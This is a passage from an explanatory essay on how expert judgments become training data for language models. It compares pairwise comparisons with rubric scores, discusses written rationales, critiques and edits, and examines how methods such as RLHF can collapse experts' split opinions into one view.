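$L$ is the advantage associated with length, and $Q$ is the advantage from everything else. Solving the equations gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$. Length therefore accounts for about 66 per cent of the original advantage over guessing, and the lawyers would choose the excellent draft 57 per cent of the time if both drafts were the same length. The estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and the confidence interval for the share due to length runs from about 44 to 94 per cent.

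The model assumes that rewriting changed only length, which is doubtful. An intermediate draft three times as long probably covers more points, such as an exception or a competing reading of a clause, and a lawyer might reasonably prefer it for that reason. Some of what the model counts as length could therefore be substance. The original comparisons give this some support, since lawyers were about as likely to choose the higher-level draft when it was slightly longer as when it was much longer.

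### Why the rubrics did badly

Drafts at different levels often earned the same points on the rubrics. Yang and colleagues compared answers to each task one criterion at a time, leaving out the deductions, and about three-quarters of these comparisons were ties. Total scores covered the whole range, so the drafts weren't all close to full marks. When marks on a criterion differed, the higher-level draft was ahead only slightly more often than the lower-level one. Excellent drafts earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1 per cent of cases and fewer in 10.5 per cent.

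Two drafts for the founder could easily tie in this way. Both might say that the fund will appoint three of the five directors, but only one explains why that matters more than the founder's 60 per cent. If the criterion is whether a draft mentions the board seats, both get the same mark.

The mismatch may be due to these particular rubrics. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 items related to one of the six qualities in the prompt, but most of those concerned completeness. Rubrics with more emphasis on analytical depth or ambiguity might have done better.

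Deductions made little difference when lawyers applied the rubrics, but they mattered a lot when GPT-5.4 did. On average, the model gave excellent drafts more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4), but it also deducted more from them (3.0 against 1.9), so they scored slightly lower overall (7.3 against 7.5). The deductions may have been larger because longer drafts gave the grader more to object to. Without deductions, GPT-5.4 scored excellent drafts above intermediate ones on 83 per cent of tasks, compared with 37 per cent when deductions were included.

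Eight language models, including GPT-5.4, repeated both kinds of judgment, and all eight had higher win rates when they compared than when they scored. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 89.0 per cent for comparing and 46.5 per cent for scoring. A lawyer's tacit knowledge is unlikely to explain these gains. More likely explanations are that the rubrics missed the intended differences, or that comparing made differences in length and style easier to see.

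### What experience did and did not change

The win rates don't show a larger benefit from comparing among lawyers with more experience. We would expect one if comparing helped mainly because it let lawyers use knowledge they couldn't put into words.

| Years in practice | Comparisons | Rubric scores | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 74.6% | 64.9% | 9.7 |
| 4 to 7 | 74.3% | 55.5% | 18.7 |
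| 8 to 11 | 67.5% | 55.5% | 12.0 |
| 12 to 15 | 68.6% | 51.4% | 17.2 |
| 16 to 19 | 63.7% | 55.0% | 8.6 |
| 20 or more | 55.7% | 50.6% | 5.0 |

The most senior lawyers benefited least from comparing, and performed close to chance with either method. That group had only seven lawyers and the least experienced group had only three, so the table is weak evidence about any one group. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by longer drafts. They may also have disagreed with the prompt's criteria for good advice, in which case it would be a mistake to call their choices wrong.

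Lawyers also often disagreed with one another. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others who had judged the same task and the same two levels in 66.2 per cent of cases. Any two such lawyers favoured the same level 55.3 per cent of the time, roughly what we would expect if each independently picked the higher level two times in three. They usually saw different versions of the drafts, which would hide some real agreement. For rubric scores, more of the lawyers judged identical drafts, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.442 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Too few lawyers compared identical drafts for the study to show which method is more consistent.

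The design does not rule out several explanations for the gap, all of which could be true at once. Lawyers may find it easier to choose than to score, or they may recognise qualities that the rubrics omit. The rubrics may have been a poor match for this prompt, and some of the advantage may come from a habit of favouring length.

The drafts were also unusual because the prompt raised or lowered all six qualities at once, whereas a real lawyer's draft might be thorough but imprecise. Yang and colleagues tried mixed drafts with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and comparing still did better than scoring, by 58 per cent to 45. They did not repeat this test with lawyers. They also did not train a model on either kind of judgment, so the study is evidence about how well lawyers sorted these drafts, not about which data would produce a better legal model.

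### Same order, different diagnosis

Unlike JudgmentBench, a medical example separates the order of cases from the point at which a label applies. Retinopathy of prematurity is a disease of the blood vessels in the eyes of premature babies and a major cause of childhood blindness. Doctors look for "plus disease", a degree of vessel abnormality that strongly influences whether they treat, and for a milder stage called pre-plus.

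In a 2016 study, six experts classified 34 images of eyes as normal, pre-plus or plus, and also compared the images in pairs. Their agreement on the classifications, measured by weighted kappa, averaged 0.27 and ranged from 0.06 to 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. When the researchers turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking by severity, the correlation between experts' rankings averaged 0.84 and never fell below 0.74. The experts often disagreed on the diagnosis but largely agreed on which eyes looked worse, though kappa and correlation are different measures, so the size of the gap between the two averages can't be interpreted directly.

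Experts can rank cases in the same order but diagnose them differently if they use different cut points. Suppose two doctors put six images in the same order from mildest to most severe, but one diagnoses plus disease from the third image upward and the other from the fifth. They would disagree about the third and fourth images. *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016) attributes the wide variation in diagnosis to such differences in cut points.

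The experts' classifications contained much of the same information about order as the comparisons, since averaging the classifications of each image produced a ranking that correlated 0.92 with the one from comparisons. On a larger set of images, rankings by experts and non-experts had an average correlation of 0.97. This agreement fits a disease whose severity varies roughly along one dimension. Seeing which of two eyes has the more abnormal vessels may take less training than knowing how much abnormality is too much. Legal drafts differ in many ways, so ranking them probably takes more expertise.

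Cut points can also move over time. *Plus disease in retinopathy of prematurity*, a later paper with the same main title, compared judgments from 2016 with judgments made about ten years earlier. The two groups of experts ranked the images almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94, but the 2016 experts diagnosed plus disease at a lower severity. A reward model fitted to comparisons from either period would learn nearly the same order, and its training data would not show that the standard for treatment had changed.

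### Combining the two for paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested a way to keep both the order and the standard. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts each for landscapes, figures, and flowers and birds. Unlike the lawyers, each expert used both methods on the same works. They gave 3,750 scores, rating each painting in whole numbers from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They also made 45,900 comparisons between pairs of paintings on the same five aspects, with ties allowed.

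The experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all experts rank the works identically and 0 when their rankings show no agreement. It averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and aspect, and the gap tended to be larger for subjective aspects such as artistic conception.

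Scores might do worse here partly because they drew on far fewer judgments. Each expert scored 50 paintings on each aspect but compared 612 pairs. The researchers report, however, that comparisons still did better with equal numbers of judgments. The five-point scale also forces many of the 50 paintings to share a score, so the scores can't separate works of similar quality. A finer scale might narrow the gap between the two methods.

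They used the scores to supply what the comparisons lacked. They first picked out paintings that the experts had scored almost alike, and called these anchors. They then estimated the quality of every painting from the comparisons using Elo, the rating system from chess, while pulling the anchors toward the values their scores implied. Finally, they converted the results to the original scale:

$$\hat{s}_i = 1 + 4\,\sigma(a q_i + b)$$

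$q_i$ is the quality of painting $i$ estimated from the comparisons, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the final score falls between 1 and 5. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to the anchors. Replacing Elo with a second statistical method gave nearly the same final scores. Without the anchors, the average gap between the two methods' scores grew from 0.157 to 0.282 points.

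The comparisons determine which of two paintings ranks higher, and the anchors determine whether the better one gets a 3 or a 4. An anchor is only as reliable as the experts' agreement on it, and experts can agree on a mistaken standard. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to score paintings, but they used the model's own comparisons instead of the experts', so this did not test which kind of expert judgment is better for training.

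### School essays

Rubric scoring and pairwise comparison differ less in schools. In *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, Steedle and Ferrara (2016) assessed comparison as a substitute for rubric scoring, and their comparisons had a reliability of about 0.89. Comparison appeals partly because it removes certain scorer biases and may need less training, which would let more teachers take part. In studies of school writing generally, comparison scores usually correlate moderately to strongly with rubric marks for the same texts, so a student's result would often be similar with either method.

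Benton and Gallacher attribute any remaining advantage of comparisons to the number of judgments and the statistical model. Marks also predicted other English results better when several examiners marked each essay or when the marks were adjusted statistically. This explanation doesn't fit JudgmentBench well. About 17 lawyers scored each level of each task, and each of them scored all three levels, so a strict lawyer would have lowered all three averages equally. Single comparisons also did better than single pairs of scores.

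The kind of rubric may explain why rubric marks and comparisons agree for essays but diverged for the lawyers. English exam marking uses broad descriptions of performance, which leave the examiner to judge how good the writing is. For example, Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, cite a top-level description that includes "precise and subtle" vocabulary. An examiner applying it can reward strengths nobody listed. A legal criterion such as whether a draft cites a particular clause leaves much less room for judgment. No study has scored the same drafts with both kinds of rubric.

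Walland and Benton also developed a compromise called levels-only marking, in which markers choose a level for each broad aspect of an essay but not an exact mark within that level. This leaves a fuller record than comparison does and skips a step that markers find slow and difficult. It keeps a standard because each level has a written description.

### The case for a written standard

Lin (2026) makes the strongest claim for rubrics in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, based on language models' grading of answers to Taiwanese national exams. Six versions of two smaller models each graded the answers to 24 open questions. For the 12 questions with the most detailed scoring guidance, the models then graded the same answers again with parts of that guidance removed.

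| What the graders saw besides the question and answer | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Nothing else | 0.628 |

A reliability of 1 would mean that any grader could replace any other. Without the official answer, graders gave scores that were higher by an average of 7.4 per cent of full marks, and they had more trouble telling good answers from weaker ones.

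Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric, so the paper's title is misleading about which part mattered. The criteria added almost nothing once a grader had a reference answer. That may be because exam questions usually have an answer that a board can publish. A single reference answer to the founder's question about Varley's lease would be little help in grading a draft that proposes delaying the fund's third board seat. Lin's experiment had no human graders or comparisons, so it supports having a written standard but doesn't show that scoring beats comparing.

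Lin's result fits with the anchors that Zhao and colleagues used, since an official answer and an agreed score both fix a point on the scale, which comparisons alone cannot do. Comparisons ordered answers better than rubric scores did with the lawyers and the painting experts, but in schools the difference was small and may come from the amount of data. Neither method recorded reasons well. In Walland and Benton's research, judges comparing essays were told that a gut reaction was fine and that they needn't explain it. JudgmentBench's rubrics do record which criteria a draft met, but drafts from different levels usually got the same mark on any one criterion.

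A developer could apply the painting method to the lease by having lawyers compare many drafts and score the few on which they closely agree. The resulting model's scores could then show which drafts are good enough to send to the founder. The lawyers would still have to explain separately what was wrong with the drafts that fell short.

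## Critiques and written reasons

A lawyer who picks a draft, or gives it a 3, still hasn't told anyone what is wrong with it. Experts can explain that in a rationale for the choice, in a critique of one answer, or in an edit, which is a change the expert makes to the answer itself. Suppose a lawyer reads drafts A and B about Varley's lease, picks A and then writes all three:

> **Rationale.** I chose A because B warns about a rent increase that isn't in the lease.

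> **Critique of A.** The sixty-day deadline is right, but the sale completes in forty days, so it is too late to meet it. The draft should also say that consent must be in writing.

> **Edit of A.** "Ask Varley for consent sixty days before the sale" becomes "Ask Varley for written consent today, and don't complete until you have it. The lease requires sixty days' notice and the sale is only forty days away."

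Each of these gives more information than the choice of A. The rationale identifies a feature that separates the two drafts. The critique identifies a fault that both drafts share, which a comparison between them could not record. The edit shows what would have satisfied the lawyer. It can also capture some tacit knowledge, because a lawyer can rewrite a pompous sentence without being able to say what was wrong with it.

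All three are also looser than a rubric. The critique doesn't specify how many points to deduct for the missed deadline, and it doesn't commit the lawyer to raising the same issues about the next draft.

### Learning the reason along with the choice

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) normally trains a policy on choices alone. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, attached a reason to each choice and trained the model to predict that as well:

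$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. The second is the imitation loss applied to the written reason $r$, weighted by $\gamma$. It trains the model to give high probability to the words "because B warns about a rent increase" when given the founder's question, both drafts and the fact that A won.

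In this study, Just and colleagues used small language models to write the reasons, usually the same model they then trained. On one of their two datasets, training on 3,000 choices with reasons worked as well as training on 9,000 without, as judged by GPT-4o. The model trained with reasons also wrote answers less than a fifth as long as those of the model trained without them.

The content of the reasons mattered. Just and colleagues shuffled the reasons so that each pair of answers had one written for a different pair, and a model trained on these won less than 1 per cent of its comparisons with the model trained on the right reasons. A model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed won 10 per cent. A model trained without reasons would probably have done much better than either, so bad reasons seem to do harm.

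General reasons, such as clarity or conciseness, helped sooner than detailed ones about a particular answer, perhaps because the same few general points recurred. That is awkward for expert data, because an expert such as a lawyer usually adds the detail.

Later studies have seldom tested whether reasons written by experts help in training models. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) collected written reasons from people with a software background for choosing one of two solutions to a programming problem. It also had to screen out annotators who might not be writing the reasons themselves. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the "expert" that reads short stories and writes out its reasoning is Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the one being trained.

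### Training a critic and an editor

A developer can also train one model to write critiques and another to revise answers using those critiques. Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA collected human data for both in *HelpSteer3* (2025). More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries wrote two to ten sentences about how helpful an answer was, and were not allowed to use language models. Other people then edited the answers to address the comments. The dataset has comments on 81,642 answers and edited versions of 14,461.

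The science and coding tasks required relevant qualifications, such as an undergraduate degree, which is much less expertise than a lawyer with ten years in practice has. Three to five people commented on each answer, and Wang and colleagues kept the three whose verdicts were closest to one another, because the outliers they inspected tended to be mistaken. In the lease example, this rule might exclude the one lawyer who looked for the rent clause and found that it didn't exist.

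Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one 70-billion-parameter model to write comments and another to make edits. The editor returned about 30 per cent of answers unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear faults. The imitation loss probably explains this, because human edits leave most of the text alone and a model that copies the draft already predicts most tokens correctly. The researchers fixed the problem with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that preferred good edits to copies and to edits that ignored the comments.

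On Arena Hard, an automatically judged test with difficult prompts, comments and edits raised the score of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 62.4 to 74.8. The score of a stronger NVIDIA model rose from 85.0 to 87.0. To see how much the comments contributed, Wang and colleagues trained an editor that never saw any. With it, the stronger model scored 84.5, compared with 86.4 with an otherwise similar editor that did see them. The margins of error are about 1.5 points either way, so the comments probably helped on hard prompts, but not by much. On easier prompts, the editor did better without them.

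Human judges also compared the NVIDIA model's answers with the output of a larger version of the system, which wrote many drafts and comments and kept the best result. Of 44 usable cases, they preferred the revised answer in 16 and the original in 7, and rated the other 21 about the same. The result is encouraging, but the 23 cases in which judges had a preference are too few to support a firm conclusion.

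Training a model on the revised answers as worked solutions can teach it to write the better version directly. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 88.8 on Arena Hard after this training, but most of its gain may have come from copying a better model, because the NVIDIA model wrote the original drafts. The NVIDIA model's score rose from 85.0 to 88.4 after training on improved versions of its own drafts, which is a fairer measure of what revision added.

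Critic models can learn without imitating people. *Critique-RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate critic to tell right answers from wrong ones and to give useful feedback. One kind of critique in *Critique-GRPO* (2025) is only a one-sentence statement that the solution is incorrect. That may be enough to make a model retry a mathematics problem, but it would give a model little idea of how to improve a letter about a lease.

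A critic's knowledge of the case seems to matter more than detailed instructions on how to write the critique. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) trained small models on a larger model's critiques of their actions. The larger model could normally see the correct actions, the user's situation and the evaluation criteria, none of which the small models saw. When the larger model lacked this information, the small models' success fell by 7.5 per cent on average. Replacing its detailed instructions with minimal ones reduced their success much less. In the lease case, a critic who doesn't know the completion date can't notice the missed deadline, however good the instructions are.

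### Turning comments into criteria

A margin comment applies to one draft, so it has to be turned into a criterion before it can be used to score new ones. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do this. The model reads a reviewer's past comments, writes a rubric, and uses it to predict what the reviewer wrote about other passages. A second model scores each prediction from 0 to 10. The first model then rewrites the criteria that led to bad predictions, and the cycle repeats ten times.

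For one reviewer of research proposals, the rubric grew from five items to nine. One new item was an objection to literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. A reviewer could plausibly care about this and forget to write it down.

Across nine tasks, the average prediction score rose from 2.90 without a rubric to 4.93 with the refined one. But in seven of the tasks, a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric, which could then be recovered from them. Scores on those tasks rose by about 2.4 points on average, compared with 0.4 on research proposals and 0.7 on language learners' essays, the two tasks with real comments. The essay task had little room to improve, since the model already scored about 8 without a rubric. The proposal task had plenty of room, so its small gain may mean that real reviewers are less consistent than a rubric.

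Experts' choices can also be used to produce criteria. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had 16 people with at least a master's degree compare pairs of long research reports on more than 5,000 questions. They then trained a model to write a rubric for each question. Much of the model's reward depended on whether the rubric scored the experts' preferred report higher. The experts also explained their choices in a few sentences, but Lv and colleagues used these explanations to audit the choices, not to train the model. The model can therefore be rewarded for a rubric that favors the preferred report on criteria the experts did not use.

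### Finding new criteria during training

No fixed rubric covers everything a model might write. Draft C showed the problem, because the lawyer could add a criterion about the missed deadline only after reading a draft that dealt with it. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, have a language model do the reading. For each question, their method works as follows:

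1. The policy writes eight answers, and an earlier version of it writes another eight.
2. A language model reads the answers in pairs, one from each version, together with the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns the important differences into new criteria with weights. Each one has to relate to something in one of the two answers.
4. It merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
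5. A grader scores the policy's answers against the old and new criteria together, and the program updates the policy.

Rezaei and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric has one criterion, that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers meet it, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds that calcium carbonate dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but not needed. Comparing them would suggest a criterion that rewards the first remark and another that discourages the second.

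A chemist would reject the first of those criteria, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. In this method, no expert chooses between the answers or checks the new criteria, so such mistakes could enter the reward uncorrected.

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, as in the usual rubric formula, and the written rubric contains only some of them. Let $g_U$ be the update to the policy that the full list would produce, and $g_R$ the update that the incomplete rubric produces. Then

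$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \;\le\; C \sum_{j\ \text{missing}} |w_j|$$

where $C$ depends on the policy and not on the rubric. If the lawyer's rubric lacks the missed deadline, worth 4 points, and a warning about moving the servers, worth 2, the sum is 6. Adding the deadline cuts it to 2. The argument assumes that every added criterion belongs on the true list and has the right weight, so it offers no support for adding the one about limewater.

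Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, was trained on two sets of human-written rubrics, one for 1,864 expert problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, and the other for general requests. The first two columns below show results from training on the expert set, and the last two show results from the general set. GPQA is a test of graduate-level science questions, and AlpacaEval compares answers to everyday requests.

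| Training | Score on experts' rubrics | GPQA | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 34.7 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written rubrics | 39.2 | 36.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 40.9 | 33.6 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, against the starting model | 41.4 | 37.6 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, against the previous version | 41.5 | 38.1 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

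Pairs produced better criteria than single answers did in every column, though the difference on the experts' own rubrics is only about half a point. The large gain on AlpacaEval mostly disappears after adjusting for length, which suggests that longer answers account for much of it. The gains on GPQA are also small. The version used has 198 questions, so two percentage points is about four questions.

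### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In its best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their responses using a theory of what would plausibly have caused them. A lawyer who tends to prefer whichever draft is on the right of the screen might sincerely credit its clear structure.

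Psychologists and philosophers still argue about how far this goes. Ericsson and Simon, in a 1984 passage quoted in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, defended verbal reports as a rich source of data when combined with other evidence. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual sceptical reading of the stocking example mistakes what introspection is supposed to report. Nisbett and Wilson thought that delay makes reports less accurate, so developers would do better to ask experts for a reason right after each comparison than at the end of the day.

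Asking people for reasons can also change what they choose. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Students who analysed their reasons and students who rated every attribute of every course both made choices that matched expert opinion less well than the choices of students who did neither.

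Wilson and Schooler suggested that analysing reasons draws attention to less important criteria, while rating many attributes makes the options look more alike. The second effect resembles a result in JudgmentBench, where lawyers often gave equal rubric marks to drafts of different quality. But the students were beginners whose judgments were compared with those of experts, so the studies don't show that explaining a choice makes an expert's judgment worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) noted that a change of attitude after thinking about reasons doesn't by itself show harm, though they suggested that such a change can have bad consequences.

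A cautious developer would have the lawyer choose first and explain afterwards. This keeps the task of explaining from influencing the choice, but also makes it easier for the lawyer to construct a reason that played no part in the choice.

Models trained as judges can have a similar problem. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, trained a model to compare two answers by writing a rationale and naming the better one. People's choices determined which of its judgments counted as correct, but nobody marked the rationales. Ye and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate the rationales from five versions of the judge, trained on between 2,000 and 50,000 pairs of judgments. As the judge's choices became more accurate, its rationales became more correct but matched those choices less well.

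In one problem, soldiers have to build a 2,000-metre line in five days and average 350 metres a day for the first three. One answer says they must build 700 metres on each of the remaining two days, and the other gives the correct figure, 475. The judge picked 475, but its rationale described the wrong answer as "straightforward and accurate" and discussed how the two answers were expressed. Ye and colleagues suspect that choices improved faster than rationales because the training signal covered only the choices.

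The rationales were still useful. Training the judge to write them made it harder to mislead when the researchers planted a strong bias in the data, such as making the better answers longer. A weaker judge also chose more accurately after reading the rationales.

### Useful reasons that did not cause the choice

Suppose the lawyer picked draft A because it was shorter, but sincerely wrote that draft B invents a rent clause. The written reason is a false account of how the lawyer decided, but it correctly describes draft B, and anyone with a copy of the lease can check it. A developer who wants a model to give good legal advice can still use it. It teaches the model not to invent clauses, which is a better lesson than preferring short answers.

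This reply is strongest for faults that somebody can verify. If the lawyer writes that B "feels evasive", there may be nothing to check except whether other lawyers agree. Even a true reason can be a poor guide to new cases. Okafor might correctly write that the fund will control the board, but board control would be a poor test for a contract that defines control by shares.

A developer can test a reason by using it to predict the lawyer's choices between new drafts, much as Yoshida and colleagues test a rubric by predicting comments. Good predictions don't prove the reason is sound, because length would also predict many lawyers' choices. The developer can also delete the rent clause from B. If the lawyer still picks A, the rationale left out something that mattered. The criterion against invented clauses is still worth keeping, and so is the lawyer's second choice, as a comparison not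 yet explained.

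## What happens to expert disagreement

Ten lawyers read the founder's question about Brackley, and all agree that the sale probably gives Brackley a right to terminate. Six would advise the founder to ask for a written waiver before completing the sale. The other four would advise saying nothing to Brackley, because asking would invite it to reopen the price. What a model learns from this split depends on the format the lawyers use to record their views. A format may lose the split, and whether that matters depends on why the lawyers disagree.

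### Why experts disagree

At least four things could lie behind the six-to-four vote.

| Source of the split | In the founder's case | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The question doesn't say whether Brackley is happy with Orrin's service | Asking the founder |
| Real uncertainty | Nobody knows how Brackley would react to a request | Nothing, until somebody asks Brackley |
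| Differing values | Some lawyers would give up a little on price to remove the risk, and others wouldn't | The founder, who bears the cost either way |
| Inconsistency | A lawyer who says "ask" on Monday might say "keep quiet" on Friday | Asking each lawyer more than once |

The vote alone doesn't show which of these is at work, and usually several are.

Psychologists have studied inconsistency the most. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide unwanted variation in professional judgment into parts. Level noise is a steady difference between people, such as one lawyer being more cautious than another in every case. Pattern noise is a difference that depends on the case, such as a usually relaxed lawyer being strict about outsourcing contracts after losing a client over one. Occasion noise is the same person judging the same case differently at different times. Calling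 pattern differences "noise" suggests they are errors, but the lawyer who lost a client may know something the others don't.

### The vote in each format

A single worked solution records one lawyer's view. If the developer happens to ask one of the six lawyers who recommend a waiver, the model receives only that recommendation, with no indication that four in ten lawyers would object.

With worked solutions from all ten experts, the imitation loss is lowest when the model advises a waiver 60 per cent of the time. In principle, imitation therefore preserves the experts' split unless the model is sampled at a temperature near zero.

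In practice, imitation can exaggerate the majority's share. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on survey questions for which the most common answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differed. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models favoured the larger group by more than its share of the data, with an average excess of 5.5 to 14.2 percentage points depending on the model and the groups. This happened after plain fine-tuning as well as after further training on comparisons or rewards. On questions the data hadn't covered, the models' answers were usually less lopsided than the data.

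When each training answer came with a chain of reasoning, the models' answers stayed close to the mix of opinions in the data. That is mildly encouraging for worked solutions, which usually include some reasoning. But the data were survey opinions with numbered options, and a language model wrote the reasoning, so the result could be different for lawyers' letters.

Whoever writes a rubric has to decide whether advising a waiver earns points, so the lawyers would probably vote on it. *MedDialogRubrics*, a 2026 test of medical consultations, had three experts vote on every proposed criterion and kept those with at least two votes. If a developer drew three of our ten lawyers at random, the panel would have a majority for the waiver two times in three. Otherwise, the advice favored by the minority of the ten would become the standard. Either way, the finished rubric contains only one view,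 and a model trained on it loses points whenever it gives the other.

For a comparison, each lawyer reads one draft that advises a waiver and one that advises silence. The Bradley–Terry model turns the six-to-four vote into a gap between the two scores:

$$r_{\text{ask}} - r_{\text{quiet}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

The score gap preserves the split exactly, since 0.41 converts back into 60 per cent. The split is lost when a developer uses the scores for reinforcement learning. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that a model trained only to maximise its score will always give the higher-scoring answer, even if people preferred it by just 51 to 49. They call this loss of the minority view "preference collapse".

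The usual penalty for moving away from a reference model softens this. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what the best possible policy does when there are two answers:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; p^{1/\beta}$$

Here $p$ is the share of people who prefer answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the reference model is equally likely to give either piece of advice, the formula gives these results for the ten lawyers:

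| $\beta$ | How often the model advises a waiver |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.99% |

Slocum and colleagues say that developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, and that the same formula holds for direct preference optimisation. A penalty strong enough to keep the 60 per cent also preserves the reference model's biases. If that model advised a waiver only one time in ten, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained model would advise one about 14 per cent of the time, although most of the lawyers favour it. Xiao and colleagues show that this bias remains even when the reward model matches people's preferences exactly.

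The formula describes the best possible result of training, and real training may stop well short of it. In the survey experiment, the sequences that ended in reinforcement learning exaggerated the majority least. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training signal weakens once most of a model's sampled answers agree.

### How physicians disagree

Medicine has the most detailed data on where expert disagreement comes from. Borgohain and Mariathas, whose analysis of HealthBench found that physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases, also tried to trace the sources. A case here is one answer judged on one criterion. They gave each of the 60,896 judgments a value of 1 if the physician thought the answer met the criterion and 0 if not, and fitted this model:

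$$\text{judgment} = \text{average} + \text{physician} + \text{criterion} + \text{remainder}$$

The physician term shows how lenient each physician is, and the criterion term shows how easy each criterion is to meet.

| Source | Share of the variation in judgments |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 81.8% |

Level noise was small. Ignoring the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion mattered more for whether an answer passed, but explained only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so rewriting the worst criteria would remove little of the disagreement.

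Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remainder as pattern noise and occasion noise, which overstates the noise. Their model has no term for the answer, so an answer that every physician passed and one that every physician failed both add to the remainder. Two physicians judging the same case disagreed about 22 per cent of the time, which implies that disagreement makes up roughly 60 per cent of the total variation. Most of the rest of the remainder, over a fifth of the total, would be real differences between answers that the physicians agreed about.

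A second analysis addresses the causes of disagreement more directly. It uses 8,526 cases in which physicians had already made a separate group judgment about the kind of uncertainty in the conversation.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of physicians disagreeing (the chance that they disagree divided by the chance that they agree) by 2.55, from about 0.15 to 0.39. Real medical ambiguity left the odds almost unchanged, at 1.01 times the baseline (confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

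The second result is surprising, but it doesn't show how far the physicians would agree on treatment, because they judged only whether an answer met a criterion. When the evidence is unclear, they may all agree that a good answer should say so, yet still treat the patient differently. Similarly, our ten lawyers might agree that a draft "explains the risk of asking Brackley" while splitting six to four on whether to ask.

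The data have other limits. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1 per cent of the cases, so most disagreements have no majority view. The uncertainty labels explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, which makes it impossible to separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Occasion noise could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies they had classed as atypical, a borderline category, and repeated their diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

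Common ways of preparing such data hide disagreement. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), which tests whether clearer rubrics help language models act as judges, uses the physicians' majority verdict on HealthBench and leaves out ties. When two physicians judge a case, every disagreement is a tie, so this mostly leaves cases on which they agreed. Clearer rubrics made the models agree more with one another but not with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) recommends separating unanimous cases from split ones before interpreting a judge's errors. Otherwise, it is unclear whether the judge made a mistake or agreed with the minority.

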